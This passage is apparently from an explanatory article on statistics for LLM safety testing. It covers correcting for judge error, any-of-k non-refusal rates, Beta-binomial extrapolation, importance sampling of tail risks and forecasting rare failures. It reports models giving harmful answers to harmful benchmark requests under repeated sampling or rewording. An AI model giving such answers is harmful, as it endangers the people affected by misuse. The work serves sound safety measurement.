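Here n is the number of judged answers, and people have labelled m<sub>0</sub> refusals and m<sub>1</sub> non-refusals. In the example, a perfect judge would give a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. With the imperfect judge and 100 hand-labelled answers of each kind, it is 1.7 points. Labelling 160 refusals and 40 non-refusals instead reduces it to 1.4 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from f. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling about ten answers of each kind first, then using the error rates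 found to decide how many more of each to label. If the test has several answers per prompt, the first term must account for that, as in the previous section.

The hand-labelled non-refusals also have to include some that the judge missed. If an evaluator takes them only from the flagged answers, the judge will have caught every one, and the evaluator will set s to 100%. A random sample avoids this, but 200 random answers in the example would contain only about 14 non-refusals to estimate s from.

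Reusing error rates from another model saves labelling, but it works only if the judge has the same error rates on both models. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, HarmBench's judge correctly labelled 45% of the selected answers to unmodified requests from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The evaluator should therefore label some answers from every model in the comparison, preferably at the temperature of the test. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the research organisation RAND for testing judges before use, but a judge that passes a general test can still do badly on a particular model's refusals.

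The formula corrects the mean and does not apply directly to the any-of-k rate. An evaluator could correct each prompt's p and put the results into the any-of-k formula, but with ten answers per prompt the estimates are very rough. If one answer in ten is flagged, correcting for the error rates in the example changes p from 10% to 9.1%, whether the flag is real or false. For any-of-k, the evaluator has to read the flagged answer to find out whether the flag is real.

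## Estimating risk beyond the samples that were drawn

An evaluator may have ten checked answers per prompt but need to know what a thousand tries would produce. If each try on a prompt independently has probability p of producing a non-refusal, the chance of at least one in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. For p = 0.05, this is 40% at k = 10 and 64% at k = 20. Extrapolating for a whole benchmark is harder because p differs between prompts, and the result at large k depends on prompts that have not yet produced any non-refusals.

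### Two shortcuts that fail

Putting the benchmark's mean non-refusal rate into the formula overstates the any-of-k rate whenever p varies between prompts, because many of the non-refusals fall on prompts that already have one. If every prompt has p = 0.05, the formula correctly gives an any-of-20 rate of 64%. But the mean is also 5% if the model always answers five prompts in a hundred and never answers the rest, and then the any-of-k rate stays at 5% however large k is. For Model A, the earlier 100-prompt example with a mean of 6%, using the mean gives 71% at k = 20, while the true rate is 18%.

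The mean is the right number if each try is a request for a randomly chosen prompt. Twenty such requests to Model A have a 71% chance of producing at least one non-refusal. This probability differs from the share of prompts that the model will eventually answer.

The other shortcut, putting each prompt's own observed rate into the formula, gives estimates that are too low on average, as in the earlier example with 20 answers. After 100 refusals in a row, the estimated chance that a prompt will ever produce a non-refusal is zero, even if the true p is 0.005 and a thousand tries would almost certainly produce at least one.

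### Modelling how p varies

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that the values of p follow a Beta distribution. This flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). When α is small, many prompts have a p very close to zero. Given p, the number of non-refusals in n answers follows a binomial distribution, so the combination is called a Beta-binomial model. The evaluator chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most likely.

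Under this model, the expected share of prompts with no non-refusal in N tries is

$$1-A_N=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}\approx C\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where A<sub>N</sub> is the any-of-N rate, Γ is the gamma function (an extension of the factorial) and C is a constant that depends on α and β. If α and β are both 1, all values of p are equally likely and the share is exactly 1/(N + 1).

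The exponent α controls how fast the remaining prompts give way. At α = 1, halving their share takes twice as many tries. At α = 0.1, it takes about a thousand times as many. (Feng and colleagues remark in one passage that a small α means risk grows rapidly with N, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

The evaluator has already measured the any-of-n rate for the n answers drawn. Dividing the approximation for N by the one for n removes C and gives what Feng and colleagues call the anchored estimator:

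$$\hat{A}_N = 1-(1-A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose 15% of prompts produce a non-refusal within ten answers, and α is 0.1. For N = 1,000, the ratio n/N is 0.01, and 0.01<sup>0.1</sup> is 0.63. The estimate is therefore 1 − 0.85 × 0.63, or about 46%. It depends heavily on α, and would be 32% if α were 0.05 and 66% if α were 0.2.

Feng and colleagues tested the estimator on 159 HarmBench requests, using twelve combinations of attack method, model and judge. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, both at a temperature of 1. For each combination, they collected 10,000 tries per request, then predicted the any-of-1,000 rate from a random 100 of them. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that put each request's observed rate into the formula.

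This is a large improvement over a weak baseline, but the test was easier than many safety forecasts would be. In half of the combinations, the true rate at 1,000 tries was above 97%, which left little room for error, especially for overestimates. The test also extrapolated only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold in the worked example. The largest error was 6 points, and nine of the twelve predictions were too low. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate, which is more dangerous in a safety estimate than overestimating.

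Researchers use the same mathematics to study how often models solve problems. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries, so it is an any-of-k rate that counts correct solutions instead of non-refusals. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) criticise the common method of plotting the rates for small k on logarithmic scales and extending a straight line. The plotted points all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and a line that fits small k may not fit large k. Some of the lines they tested predicted success rates above 100%.

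Kazdan and colleagues also fit a Beta-binomial model, but they choose which problem to sample as they go. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the problem with the fewest attempts. In a refusal test, most samples would then go to prompts that the model has never answered, which matter most at large k. On mathematics problems, programming problems and the harmful requests in AdvBench, their predictions were closer than the older methods' predictions to rates measured from 10,000 attempts per item.

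### What the samples leave open

A Beta distribution has no prompts with p exactly 0, so the Beta-binomial model predicts that every prompt will eventually fail. This is wrong for Model A, which has 80 prompts with p = 0. Its any-of-10 rate is about 15%, as in the worked example, but its any-of-k rate never rises above 20%. Fitting the Beta-binomial model to ten answers to each of a very large number of prompts with Model A's mix of p values gives an α of about 0.04. The anchored estimator then predicts a rate of 29% at 1,000 tries and 47% at a million.

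Feng and colleagues describe a version of the model in which a share of prompts can never fail, so the any-of-N rate levels off below 100%. That share is hard to estimate, because a prompt with p = 0 and one with p = 0.000001 would both almost certainly give 100 refusals in 100 samples. Yet a million samples would include at least one answer to the second prompt 63% of the time. Lin, Suri and colleagues argue in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* that finite sampling cannot establish that a model is safe.

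A fitted distribution can pass a goodness-of-fit test and still be wrong, because the test cannot distinguish between prompts with different true values of p if the model refused them every time. Nine of the twelve combinations in Feng and colleagues' study passed such a test. Kazdan and colleagues note that their fitted prediction might not approach the true rate even with unlimited samples, because the real values of p may not follow a Beta distribution. With 10,000 tries per item, they also could not check predictions that depend on probabilities below about one in 10,000.

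Singh and Singh (2026) replied to this work in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proving that the problem is general. Sampling more answers per prompt narrows down how p could vary across prompts, but no finite number of answers determines its distribution. For any number of answers per prompt n, there are two distributions of p that give identical probabilities for every count from 0 to n, yet have different any-of-k rates when k is larger than n. Adding prompts cannot distinguish the two distributions, because both give the same probabilities for the observed counts, however many prompts are used.

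Without assuming a Beta distribution, an evaluator can still calculate a range. Singh and Singh show that for k larger than n,

$$(1-A_n)^{k/n}\;\le\;1-A_k\;\le\;1-A_n$$

If A<sub>10</sub> is 15%, the rate at 1,000 tries could be anywhere from 15% (if the model always answers 15% of the prompts and never answers the others) to almost 100% (if all prompts have the same p). It is therefore the Beta assumption that narrows this range to an estimate of 46%.

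The full set of counts gives a narrower range than the any-of-n rate alone. Singh and Singh calculated this range for public data on 140 programming problems, each of which Llama-3-70B had attempted 10,000 times. Even with perfect knowledge of how often each count occurs in 16 tries, the share solved within 1,000 tries could have been anywhere from 22.5% to 49.7%. The actual figure was 28.7%. With 64 tries per problem, the range almost disappeared for these problems but remained noticeable for two sets of mathematics results.

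The Beta-binomial model did reasonably well on the same data. When fitted to counts from 64 tries, it predicted the share of problems solved within 1,000 tries with errors of 0.2 to 4.2 percentage points across four sets of results. In one set, it underestimated the share left unsolved by a factor of more than 85 because one problem was far harder than the other 126, but its error in the share solved was only 0.2 points. An error like this would hardly affect an estimate of how many requests a model will eventually answer, though it would matter to someone counting the problems that remain.

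If the Beta assumption holds, it is best to divide a fixed number of samples among many prompts, with a few answers each. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues with 10,000 samples in total, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts. If the evaluator doubts the assumption, more answers per prompt are worthwhile, since only they narrow the range that the data allow. Singh and Singh recommend reporting the directly measured rates, the range and any model-based forecast separately, and checking the forecast against samples not used to fit it.

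### Measuring small probabilities directly

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, avoided extrapolation by drawing 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests at a temperature of 1. The requests came from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no attack added. The table gives the share of requests for which the judge scored at least one answer as harmful.

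| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have the same greedy score. When sampled, Qwen gave harmful answers to more of the requests at first, but Llama overtook it after about 1,000 samples per request.

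With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged a random one in 10,000 safe answers would falsely flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. The low rate for Olmo shows that the judge doesn't make random errors that often on Olmo's answers, but it could still make them on Llama's. The 74% is therefore hard to interpret without manually checking the flagged answers.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is also expensive, so Angell and colleagues developed a cheaper way to estimate the probability of a harmful response. They sample from a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the modification. This technique is called importance sampling. For k answers y<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>k</sub> to a prompt x, the estimate is

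$$\hat{p}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(y_i\mid x)}{Q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

where P is the probability of the answer under the original model, Q is its probability under the copy, and h is 1 if the judge finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the copy gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each of them is 1,000 times as likely under the copy as under the original. In 500 samples, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as one-thousandth, so the estimate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. The evaluator would need about 30,000 ordinary samples for a 95% chance of seeing even one such answer.

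The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples and required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator cannot use it on a closed commercial model. Some of its estimates, including one of five in a trillion, are also far too small to check.

Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the refusals. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer enormously, in one case from about one in eight million to 28% for a request to Llama-3.1-8B. A person who gets a refusal may well rephrase the question. The formula for k identical tries does not cover this case, and even a perfect estimate of p for one wording can be a poor guide to that person's chance of success.

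### Forecasting from tested prompts to new ones

A deployed model receives many more prompts than any benchmark contains, and some of them will have a higher p than every prompt in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how high p will go. They first estimate, for each test prompt, the probability of the unwanted behaviour. If Q(n) is the probability that one prompt in n exceeds, they found that for large n it roughly follows

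$$-\ln Q(n)\approx c\,n^{-b}$$

for some constants b and c. On suitable logarithmic scales this is a straight line, which they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend to larger n.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above 0.001. The values of −ln Q are 9.21 and 6.91, so a tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q by 0.75. Another tenfold increase brings it to 5.18, so about one prompt in 10,000 should have a failure probability above 0.0056. For one prompt in 100,000, the threshold is about 0.02. A developer could therefore expect a deployment with 100,000 prompts to include one that fails about 2% of the time, although no prompt in a test of 1,000 is likely to fail nearly that often.

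Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among as many as 90,000 prompts. For misuse requests, 86% of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it may be enough for a developer to judge whether a failure is likely to appear soon after release.

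Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a program can compute without sampling. A model can word the same information in many other ways, so this probability may be far below the chance of a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test with repeated sampling on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5.

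Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates to address this weakness. They split the 7,725 reworded requests at random, used 30% to predict the highest probabilities among the other 70%, and found the predictions reliable. But a random split puts different wordings of the same request in both groups, and the group being predicted was little more than twice the size of the other. The result therefore does not show that the method can predict risk for new kinds of request.

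Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and their largest extrapolation covers a factor of 1,000. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains how larger extrapolations can fail. If one prompt in 100 million is of an especially dangerous kind, a test with a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment with ten billion will contain about a hundred. The highest test scores then don't reflect the danger, so the forecast is too low. Random noise in the scores tends to make the forecast too high, so the two errors can partly offset each other.

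### From a failure rate to a number of incidents

Broadwater multiplies the mean failure rate by the number of queries to forecast 19,504 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma 3N and 7,821 for GPT-OSS. This is sound if the rate applies to those queries. If failures come in clusters, the expected number stays the same, but the actual number would vary more around it.

However, the rate comes from 90 harmful benchmark prompts at temperature zero. The forecast applies to a service where every user sends requests like these, but most ordinary traffic is harmless. If one request in 1,000 were like these, 100,000 requests would include about 100 of them, and the same rates would give about 20 failures for Gemma and 8 for GPT-OSS, apart from any failures on the harmless requests. Counting only answers that the judge labelled harmful, there would be about five for Gemma and one for GPT-OSS.

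The five-digit figures also look more precise than they are. If Gemma fails on some prompts nearly every time and on others almost never, the standard error from using only 90 prompts is about 4.2 percentage points. Another set of 90 similar prompts could easily give a forecast several thousand higher or lower.

Broadwater describes the calculation as a first approximation that does not cover users who adapt to refusals. It also leaves out the provider's other defences. A filter that blocked 90% of harmful answers before they reached the user would cut incidents by the same proportion, and suspending accounts after repeated harmful requests would mainly limit people who keep retrying. To forecast incidents for a real service, a provider would need to measure how often users send each kind of request and run the test on the whole system, including its filters and account rules.
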